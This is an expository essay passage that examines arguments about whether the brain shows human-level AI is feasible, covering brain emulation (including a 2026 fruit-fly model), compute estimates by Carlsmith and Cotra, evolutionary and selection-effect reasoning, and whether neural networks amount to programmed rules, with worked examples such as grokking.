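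This objection rules out simulating a brain particle by particle for the foreseeable future. But Chalmers's argument requires only that a simulation approximate the brain's behavior. A brain has about a trillion times fewer synapses than particles, and a model of neurons and synapses may be detailed enough, though nobody knows yet. If it is, most of the details that Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can measure are irrelevant. Their figure of 10²⁶ therefore shows that the emulation argument depends on finding a simpler description that works, and that Deutsch's principle cannot supply one.

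They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a model for predicting an open environment. This argument is weaker, because a simulation that follows the laws of a person's brain would, unlike a recording, respond to each new question much as she would. It would be unable to foresee what its surroundings would do next, but the person has the same limitation.

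### How brains cope

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic surroundings without any preparation, and they hold that human beings have it. So at least one kind of physical system has this ability. A brain, like a network, can draw only on the past. Evolution shaped it in surroundings that no longer exist, and the person has had a few decades of experience.

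Without patterns that carry over from old situations to new ones, brains would fail as badly as networks. Brains succeed, so such patterns must exist. Landgrebe and Smith do not identify them or explain why only an organism could use them. They argue that people cannot write a mathematical model of intelligence, but evolution produced brains without one, by keeping what worked. Training is a little like this, since engineers keep the weights that do well without writing down how a network should recognize a face.

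Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is still a mathematical model, only an implicit one, and that no such model captures a complex system as a whole. A brain differs from a program in that it is a complex system and does not have to model one. This difference would matter if a program had to duplicate the brain or predict the world completely, but a brain doesn't predict the world completely either. It notices when something unexpected happens and adjusts, often after making a mistake. A program can also keep learning while in use, and then its examples no longer come only from a distribution fixed in the past. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that no learning system will stay reliable through continual change, but the argument from non-ergodicity does not show this, because it would apply to people too.

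One of their predictions, that machines will fail on sequences of words absent from their training material, is specific enough to test. Taken literally, it is already false, since most long sentences are new and language models regularly handle new sentences. They presumably mean situations that are new in some deeper way. To test that version, they would have to say beforehand how different a situation must be, and then check whether people cope with it better than machines do.

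### Whether the model has to be a model of people

Both arguments concern reproducing human beings. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds when it does what a human might do, and Landgrebe and Smith's book argues against the possibility of a very close emulation of human intelligence. But an artificial system could be as intelligent as people while behaving quite unlike them. AI research has usually aimed to match what the brain accomplishes, whether or not the program resembles a brain.

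In chess, for example, a program would need a good model of a particular grandmaster to predict his moves, but to beat him it only needs to find strong moves. Chess programs have done this for decades by methods that no human player uses. They can also improve by playing against themselves, without any examples of human play. Even if its proof were sound, the Ingenia Theorem would not apply to a program trained this way, because the program is not trained to match D.

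Landgrebe and Smith would object that chess is a closed system with fixed rules, while conversation, nursing and business are not. The objection has some force, because it is much harder to judge whether someone has comforted a grieving friend well than to say who won a game of chess. Tasks like comforting a friend depend on how people react, so a program that performs them needs to know a good deal about people, but it does not need to predict them exactly. Nurses and shopkeepers deal successfully with strangers without a model of the human brain and without being able to predict what the strangers will say next.

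This reply weakens the case of anyone who argues from the brain, because the brain's success is no evidence that a method that does not copy it will work.

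## What the brain's existence says about cost and timing

Even if the brain proves that intelligence is physically possible, anyone making plans still wants to know how hard it would be to build another intelligent machine, and how long it would take. The brain seems to help here too, because it runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs use. If nature can produce intelligence that needs so little power, engineers should presumably be able to build it at an affordable cost.

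### Planets and soap bubbles

Hubert Dreyfus objected to this reasoning in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He pointed out that planets do not solve the differential equations physicists use to describe their motion around the sun. Similarly, a cyclist keeps his balance by shifting his weight whenever he starts to fall. He rides in a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of his speed, but he doesn't know this rule, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think he follows it unconsciously. In Dreyfus's view, the fact that people think gives "no grounds for optimism" about reproducing thinking on a digital computer.

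Topper turned these remarks into an argument about power consumption. A soap bubble takes the shape with the smallest surface its boundary allows, without calculating any areas. A computer that predicts the shape may need a lot of computing power. Perhaps evolution likewise selected structures that behave intelligently by their nature, without computing anything. The brain's low power consumption would then not indicate how much power a computer needs to compute the same behavior.

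Four weeks after publishing this argument, Topper (2023) rejected it in *Is the Human Brain a Computer?* He had come to think that a bubble does physical work to reach its shape, and that it took work to set the planets moving. He had also forgotten about time. A computer can calculate in less than a second where Mars will be in fifty years, while Mars takes fifty years to get there.

Bubbles also fail at hard problems. One such problem is finding the shortest network of lines that joins a set of points, called a Steiner tree. This is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. According to a well-known story, soap film forms the shortest network in moments when two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped in soapy water. Aaronson (2005), in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, discusses a paper that used the story to argue that every problem whose solutions are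 quick to check is also quick to solve. Its argument was that film finds the shortest network quickly and a computer can simulate film without much delay, so a computer can find the network quickly too. Aaronson tried the experiment himself and found no reason to believe the story.

Even with only four pegs, a film can settle on a network that isn't the shortest. Suppose the pegs stand at the corners of a rectangle 12 centimeters long and 10 wide. The shortest network has a central line parallel to the long sides, with two branches at each end, and measures 12 + 10√3, or about 29.3 centimeters. If the central line forms parallel to the short sides, the network measures 10 + 12√3, or about 30.8 centimeters. Any small change makes this second network longer, so a film that reaches it stays there. With more pegs, there are more of these longer networks in which a film can get stuck.

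Topper's last reason was the extended Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a digital computer can simulate any physical system efficiently. Quantum computers seem to be an exception, since they can factor large numbers faster than any known method for ordinary computers. But few scientists think the brain relies on quantum algorithms. The physicist Max Tegmark argued that the brain lacks the shielding such algorithms need, so its surroundings would disrupt them too quickly. Topper therefore saw no reason to expect that simulating a brain would take exponentially more computation than the brain itself does.

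This answers the worry that a simulation might need unlimited computation, but it doesn't establish how much it would need. A simulation is efficient in this sense if the computation it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Simulating a brain atom by atom might meet that condition, but Topper himself considers it hopeless.

Dreyfus thought that the laws of physics might rule out simulating the brain's physics. He cited Hans Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. But a brain has roughly 10²⁶ particles, so one gram of computer working at that limit could process 2 × 10²¹ bits per second for each particle. The limit matters much less for a step-by-step approximation of a brain than for searches that grow exponentially, which were Bremermann's concern. Real computers come nowhere near the limit,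 so in practice a simulation would have to leave out most of the brain's detail.

### How much detail a copy needs

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation that sorted possible emulations by level of detail, from models of entire brain regions down to individual molecules. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, take from it the cost of simulating one neuron at several levels. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons, slightly more than a human brain has, gives the cost of a whole brain in real time:

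| What the model represents | Operations per second for one neuron | For a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behavior | 1.2 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

The most demanding of these models needs about ten billion times as much computing power as the least demanding. Knowing that the brain is a machine does not help anyone choose between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls it an unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Candidates include glial cells, which surround and support neurons, and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

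They call a model that need only match a system's outputs a simulation, not an emulation. Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate her style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

### The worm and the fly

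A connectome is a wiring map of a nervous system, showing which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

The map alone does not determine what the neurons do. A neuron that receives signals from two others computes OR if either signal is enough to make it fire, and AND if it needs both at once, but the wiring is the same in both cases. To tell which it computes, researchers have to record from the living neurons, preferably while switching some of them on and off, or learn to infer their behavior from their structure and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably infer function from structure, and that researchers very rarely have both a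 map and recordings from the same animal.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how long the second part can take. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. By 2025 they had about ten maps of its nervous system but could record only about half of its neurons at once. Their models combined a nervous system, a body and an environment, and reproduced some basic behaviors. Zanichelli and colleagues call a recording whole-brain only if it captures more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, and nobody had done that at the level of single neurons in any animal. The closest recordings captured about 80 percent, in larval zebrafish.

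Work on the fruit fly has gone faster. Researchers have complete, corrected maps of a female's brain and of a male's brain and nerve cord. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a map of the adult brain into a working model with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, whose effect fades over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Even with neurons this simple, the model correctly predicted parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming, which is good evidence that some behavior depends mainly on the wiring.

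In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the company described the model as a complete emulation of a fly's brain. According to Carboncopies, a group concerned with brain emulation, Eon's chief executive also appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly.

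Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate the model's sensory neurons, and the model's activity changes. A few output neurons then steer the body, and its movements change the sensory input. In the demonstration, the fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

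But the brain model controls the legs indirectly, by sending simple commands, such as "turn" or "go forward", to separate programs that engineers had trained to imitate a fly's walk. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The model uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a fly's brain to its body, and the engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these affects the movement. The visual system was connected but had little effect on what the fly did. The model also has almost no learning, hunger or hormones, so it cannot respond differently to sugar after a meal.

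Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group got a network based on a worm's connectome to drive a digital fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. If a worm's wiring can do that with the help of machine learning, a lifelike walk is weak evidence that the wiring behind it is right. A better test would be to silence particular neurons in the model and in living flies and compare the results.

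None of this makes a human emulation impossible, but current work is far from achieving one. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see its synapses is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a young zebrafish's. Better software could bring the price down much further. But the worm was mapped about forty years ago and still has no working emulation, so a cheap human map would not tell us when to expect a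 human one.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

People who expect human-level AI to come from machine learning don't need a map of the brain. They sometimes use the brain only to estimate how much computing a human mind requires. The best-known estimate of this kind is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI would be able to do various human tasks. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

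His mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model what the brain's parts do. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computation that program uses to the whole brain. A third method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, and a fourth is based on how much information the brain's parts can send to one another.

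Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be needed. He assumed the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. His estimate covers the hardware needed to run that software, but not when the software will exist.

### From operations to dates

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to turn such figures into dates in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as human-level AI. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.

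Ajeya Cotra based her forecast of transformative AI on several biological estimates, which she called anchors. One was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. Another was the computation performed by all the nervous systems that existed during the evolution of humans, about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to anchors between these two, which combined the brain's estimated speed with assumptions about how much data a network of that size would need. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The two extreme anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depended mainly on her judgment about how machines learn.

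Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. His main objection was that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. For example, a brain running on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours over 30 years. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, drew about 150 kilowatts and so used that much energy in a day and a half, but this was no evidence that it was close to thinking.

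Cotra could fairly reply that operations matter more than watts, because a program that needs 10¹⁵ operations per second will run too slowly on a machine that provides fewer. But a better program might need fewer operations than the brain, and a fast enough machine still needs the right program. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹³ operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed it in 2002, eight years before he expected, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

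### Thirty years of thought and one training run

The lifetime anchor is now easy to check against a real system. Thirty years are about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, a language model it released in July 2025. That is about 500 times as many, or what a brain would do in nearly 16,000 years. The result changes a great deal with the brain's assumed speed:

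| Brain's operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | about 10²² | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁴ | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | about 10²⁶ | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | about 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 as much |

If Carlsmith's central figure is roughly right, xAI apparently paid for hundreds of human lifetimes' worth of computation to train Grok 4. Grok 4 could do many things that most people can't, but it could not do everything an average person can. This would refute the prediction that human-level AI will arrive as soon as a training run uses as much computation as a human upbringing. It would not refute Cotra's forecast, which gave the lifetime anchor little weight. It would also count against a skeptic's claim that nobody could ever afford a human lifetime's worth of computation.

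The comparison with the brain can't show whether more computation will close the remaining gap. Evolution had already shaped the structure of a newborn's brain, and the figure of 10²⁴ operations leaves out that earlier work. People and language models also learn from different things. A person has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words by age 30, while developers train large language models on many trillions. A person also learns by seeing, touching and moving things, which a language model mostly does not. The brain evidently learns more from each word, and nobody knows how much of that difference a better learning method could remove. The answer affects the forecast far more than the exact number of operations does.

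### If evolution could do it

Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, so engineers, who have both, should be able to do it too, and much faster. Moravec compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before people managed it. Chalmers also used this argument, which does not depend on copying a brain, to support his prediction.

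Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument. In one, engineers would rerun evolution on computers. To estimate the computing power needed, they assume that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time and that a computer must simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. They arrive at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model neurons are. The low figure looks like a mistake, because their simplest model neuron needs about one operation per second, so simulating 10²⁵ of them a billion times faster than real time would take 10³⁴. Grok 4's training, spread over a year, averages about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, some 600 trillion times less than 10³⁴.

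Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. They would not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and they could select for intelligence alone, while natural selection also favored traits that helped animals survive parasites, cold and hunger. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and this version of the argument depends on the answer.

The other version uses evolution's success only as a sign that the problem is not very hard. If a blind process found a solution, good solutions are probably common, and clever people should find one in their own way. Shulman and Bostrom note that this argument needs a separate premise about how good engineers are at finding solutions. Anyone confident enough in engineers' ability doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to succeed even at problems that evolution could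 not solve.

### The selection effect

Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. We cannot infer this just from the fact that it evolved on Earth, because of an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In either case, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they cannot tell from that observation alone which possibility is true.

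Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of them finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the group that exists. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. On the self-indication assumption, her existence also favors tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. This cancels the evidence from her room number, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

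The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument, because far more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily. Even without fossil evidence, the assumption would make easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the alternative. Many people will see that as a reason to distrust it. The assumption also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as one gave this any chance beforehand.

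Under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence has to come from facts that observers were not bound to find. One such fact is that some kinds of intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses and crows were clever, so these animals' abilities are evidence that memory and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve from simple nervous systems. They are weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, which evolved only once as far as anyone knows. All these animals also inherited their nerve cells from the same ancestor, and the selection effect could hide any amount of luck in how those cells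 first evolved.

Timing gives another clue. Call a step in evolution hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Among planets that complete them all within their habitable time *T*, the share that has finished by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)*ⁿ*. Humans appeared with about a fifth of the Earth's habitable time left, so *t*/*T* is about 0.8:

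| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as the Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

Dozens of hard steps are therefore unlikely, though a few are not. The same model makes it very improbable that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. It still allows for one, and sets no limit on how improbable that step could be.

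It matters to engineers which steps in evolution were hard. A hard origin of life would be no obstacle to AI, because nobody has to create a living cell to write a program. But if the hard step was developing nerve cells, or whatever separates people from crows, engineers may have to find something that evolution found only by luck. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence from animals and timing counts against many ways in which intelligence might have been extremely hard to evolve, and so moderately supports the evolutionary argument.

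Even so, "not extremely hard" doesn't imply a date. Evolution took more than half a billion years to get from the first nervous systems to human beings, through trial and error across an enormous number of animals. How much faster engineers can be depends on how good their methods are, which we can judge only by what they have built.

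## Whether modern AI is a large collection of programmed rules

Skeptics often describe existing AI as just a huge number of programmed instructions. A computer only carries out its program, they argue, so a language model running on ordinary computers only carries out instructions, which a patient clerk with enough paper could also follow. On this view, neural networks resemble the brain only superficially. Longer programs will do more of what programs already do, and the brain's example gives no reason to expect general intelligence from them.

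The objection has force because a digital computer's behavior does follow entirely from its program, the numbers in its memory and its inputs. But the objection's conclusion also depends on where the instructions came from and how well they work in cases nobody foresaw.

### From Lovelace to Cyc

The best-known version dates from the 1840s and concerns the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In a passage that Turing (1950) quotes, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

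Turing replied that people who write a program do not necessarily know everything it will do. Machines often surprised him, and he thought philosophers overlooked this because they tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences. He had written a small program for a computer in Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its next output from the previous ones. This reply is weaker than it looks, because surprise shows that the observer has not done the calculation. Turing himself expected critics to say that his surprise did the machine no credit.

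Turing's better reply was about learning. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write it. He therefore proposed writing a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and teaching it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and Turing thought Lovelace's remark sounded strange when applied to such a machine. He also explained how a machine's rules could change if they already determined everything it would ever do. The rules for learning stay fixed, and learning changes only lesser rules, much as Congress can change the laws while the Constitution stays the same.

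For decades, most AI researchers wrote their systems' rules themselves. Cyc, Lenat's common-sense project, relied on hand-entered statements such as "All trees are plants". Dreyfus saw a pattern of early successes followed by failures to scale up in the AI of this period. Topper, who rejects much of Dreyfus's philosophy, calls this criticism "essentially spot on", since researchers have largely abandoned writing rules by hand.

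Turing had already described one difficulty with relying on programmed rules. A driver should stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a faulty light may show both. A programmer can add a rule that drivers should stop in that case, but that rule may cause another difficulty, and so on. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, but he denied that this showed people are not machines. He distinguished "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", such as the law that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Such laws may still completely determine what people do, even if no set of rules tells them what to do in every situation.

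The skeptic's description is accurate for Cyc, which depended on explicit "if this, do that" rules that programmers wrote, but neural networks work differently.

### What programmers write and what training sets

Engineers write some parts of a neural network and leave others to training:

| Part of a language model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The number of layers and the operations in each | Engineers choose them |
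| The procedure for changing the weights | Engineers write it |
| The training text | Mostly other people wrote it, and engineers select it |
| The weights, often many billions of them | The training procedure calculates them from the text |

A network with a single node can show how training sets a weight. Suppose the node estimates how many hours a house takes to clean by multiplying the number of rooms by one weight and the number of bathrooms by another, then adding the results. The weights start at 0.5 and 0.3. The first training example is a house with two rooms and one bathroom, which took 2 hours to clean.

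1. Prediction: 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 hours.
2. Error: 1.3 − 2 = −0.7 hours. Training reduces the square of the error, which is 0.49.
3. Slope: for each weight, the squared error changes at a rate of 2 × error × input. This is −2.8 for the room weight and −1.4 for the bathroom weight, so raising either weight reduces the error.
4. Weight change: subtract 0.05 times the slope. The room weight rises to 0.64 and the bathroom weight to 0.37.

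The new prediction is 1.65 hours, so one step halved the error. Many pairs of weights would fit this house exactly, but data from other houses narrows the choice. If a house with one room and one bathroom took 1.2 hours, repeated steps on both examples would bring the weights to 0.8 and 0.4. An engineer wrote the instruction in step 4 and chose the number 0.05, but nobody entered those weights or knew beforehand that a room takes 48 minutes.

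Large networks learn the same way, except the program has to calculate a slope for every weight in every layer. It does this by working backward from the output, a method called backpropagation. For a language model, each example is a passage of text, and the correct output is whatever comes next.

A trained model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The program replaces each token of the text so far with a list of numbers and passes the lists through the network's layers. In a transformer, the usual type of network for language, most layers have two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The second, a group of nodes, then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the program calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.

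Suppose that the text is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and, to keep the example small, that the vocabulary contains only three tokens. The scores are invented. Each probability is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score, divided by the total for all three:

| Token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 5 | 148.4 | 87% |
| Houston | 3 | 20.1 | 12% |
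| Paris | 1 | 2.7 | 2% |

The program picks a token, usually "Austin", adds it to the text and starts again. It contains no instruction about Dallas. The same program with random weights would do the same kinds of multiplication and addition but produce gibberish, so almost everything that makes the model useful is in the weights.

Lovelace's remark therefore fits the training procedure but not the trained model. Engineers ordered the machine to reduce its errors, but they did not know how to order it to do most of what it learned to do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, states in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that nobody programs them directly and that the strategies they learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

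### Networks as if-then rules

In another sense, some networks are collections of if-then rules. A common type of node, called a rectifier, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then passes on the total if it is above zero and passes on zero otherwise. If there are two inputs, every possible pair can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Each node divides the sheet along a straight line and is on at one side and off at the other. Several nodes divide the sheet into regions. Within a region no node switches on or off, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula.

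*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the maximum number of regions for one layer of *n* nodes. With two inputs, the maximum is 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Three nodes therefore produce at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, one fewer than the eight combinations of on and off. The network is equivalent to at most seven rules of the form "if the input is in this region, use this formula".

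Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows how to rewrite such a network exactly as a tree of yes-or-no questions with a formula at the end of each branch. In one example he trained a tiny network to calculate the square of a number, using 5,000 numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. The tree had 16 branches, but many of them asked for the impossible, such as a number below −1.16 and above 0.32. Five rules remained:

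| If *x* is | the output is |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| between −1.16 and 0.11 | −*x* − 0.12 |
| between 0.11 and 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| between 0.32 and 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

The network gives 4.11 for 2, which is close to 4. It gives about 32 instead of 100 for 10, which is far outside its training range. It also gives 0.64 for 1 but 0.88 for −1, though both squares are 1, so it has not learned that a number and its negative have the same square. The network fits the skeptic's description, except that nobody programmed its rules.

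Larger networks are harder to describe as collections of rules. Montúfar and colleagues' formula gives at most 2,081 regions for 64 nodes with two inputs. With 64 inputs or more, the nodes can be on or off in every combination, giving up to 2⁶⁴ regions, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Yet a layer with 64 inputs and 64 nodes has only 4,160 adjustable numbers. The rules for these regions therefore cannot be independent, unlike the entries in Cyc, which largely were. Changing one weight changes a vast number of rules at once. Jaakkola and Lee similarly point out in *Locally Constant Networks* that *M* nodes can represent a decision tree with 2*ᴹ* endpoints.

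Depth adds another kind of sharing. Montúfar and colleagues compare a layer to a fold. If someone folds a sheet of paper twice and cuts a hole through it, the unfolded sheet has four holes. Similarly, when a layer gives the same output for several regions of inputs, later layers treat those regions alike, so the network does not have to learn the same thing separately for each.

Not every neural network can be translated exactly into a finite tree. Aytekin notes that smooth nodes, which have no sharp switching point, would need a tree with infinitely many branches. Many language models use smooth nodes, and attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so a finite tree of linear formulas can only approximate these models.

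### A list of every answer

The crudest collection of rules would be a lookup table of ready-made answers. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and accepts texts of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ made sense, that would leave about 10⁶⁹⁹. A model with even a few trillion weights cannot store a separate answer for each. It may have memorized some passages, but it has to use the same weights to respond to many texts that nobody has written before.

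In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers had given it a table of every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine would find a conversation in the table that began with whatever the two sides had said so far, and give the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on a system's internal organization.

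Chalmers's behavioral definition has the awkward consequence that Block's machine is intelligent. Nobody could build the machine, but Block needed only a case that is possible in principle. His example is therefore an objection to defining intelligence by behavior, but a much weaker objection to using behavior as evidence of intelligence. No real system is big enough to hold the list, so a system that converses sensibly about new subjects must be producing its answers in some other way.

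A system's internal organization matters even to someone who cares only about behavior, because researchers can test just a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and how the system handles the rest depends on what it has learned. A general method can handle inputs for which a lookup table has no entry.

### Algorithms that nobody wrote

The clearest example of a general method comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

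The network soon memorized all the training pairs but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent, although nobody had changed the program or added examples. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network was doing. It represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn and 60 degrees more, which is the position of 2, and five hours after 9 o'clock it is indeed 2 o'clock. The network did this with sines and cosines, combining them by a rule from school trigonometry:

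cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

For numbers *a* and *b*, the network then gave each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With *k* equal to 1, a neighboring answer would score 0.998. The network used five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbors about −2.

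To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's calculations, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies, its performance improved slightly. They found that the general method had developed gradually, before the sudden rise in accuracy. The rise came when weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorized answers. Without any such pressure toward small weights, grokking did not occur.

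Later work extends the result. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network learned modular addition from pictures of numbers, again using periodic features and trigonometry. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines multiplication modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had found a dense mixture of frequencies in networks that had learned this task, which suggested a messier method. The pattern turned out to be simple when analyzed with mathematics suited to multiplication, because the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A mechanism can evidently look disordered because researchers analyzed it with the wrong tool.

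These results show that a network can do more than store examples or follow a method that a programmer gave it. But the networks were small, each learned a single exact task, and Nanda's was trained on nearly a third of all possible cases. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that different training settings can lead to quite different mechanisms. A language model learns a vast number of tasks at once and may handle arithmetic differently.

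### A bag of heuristics

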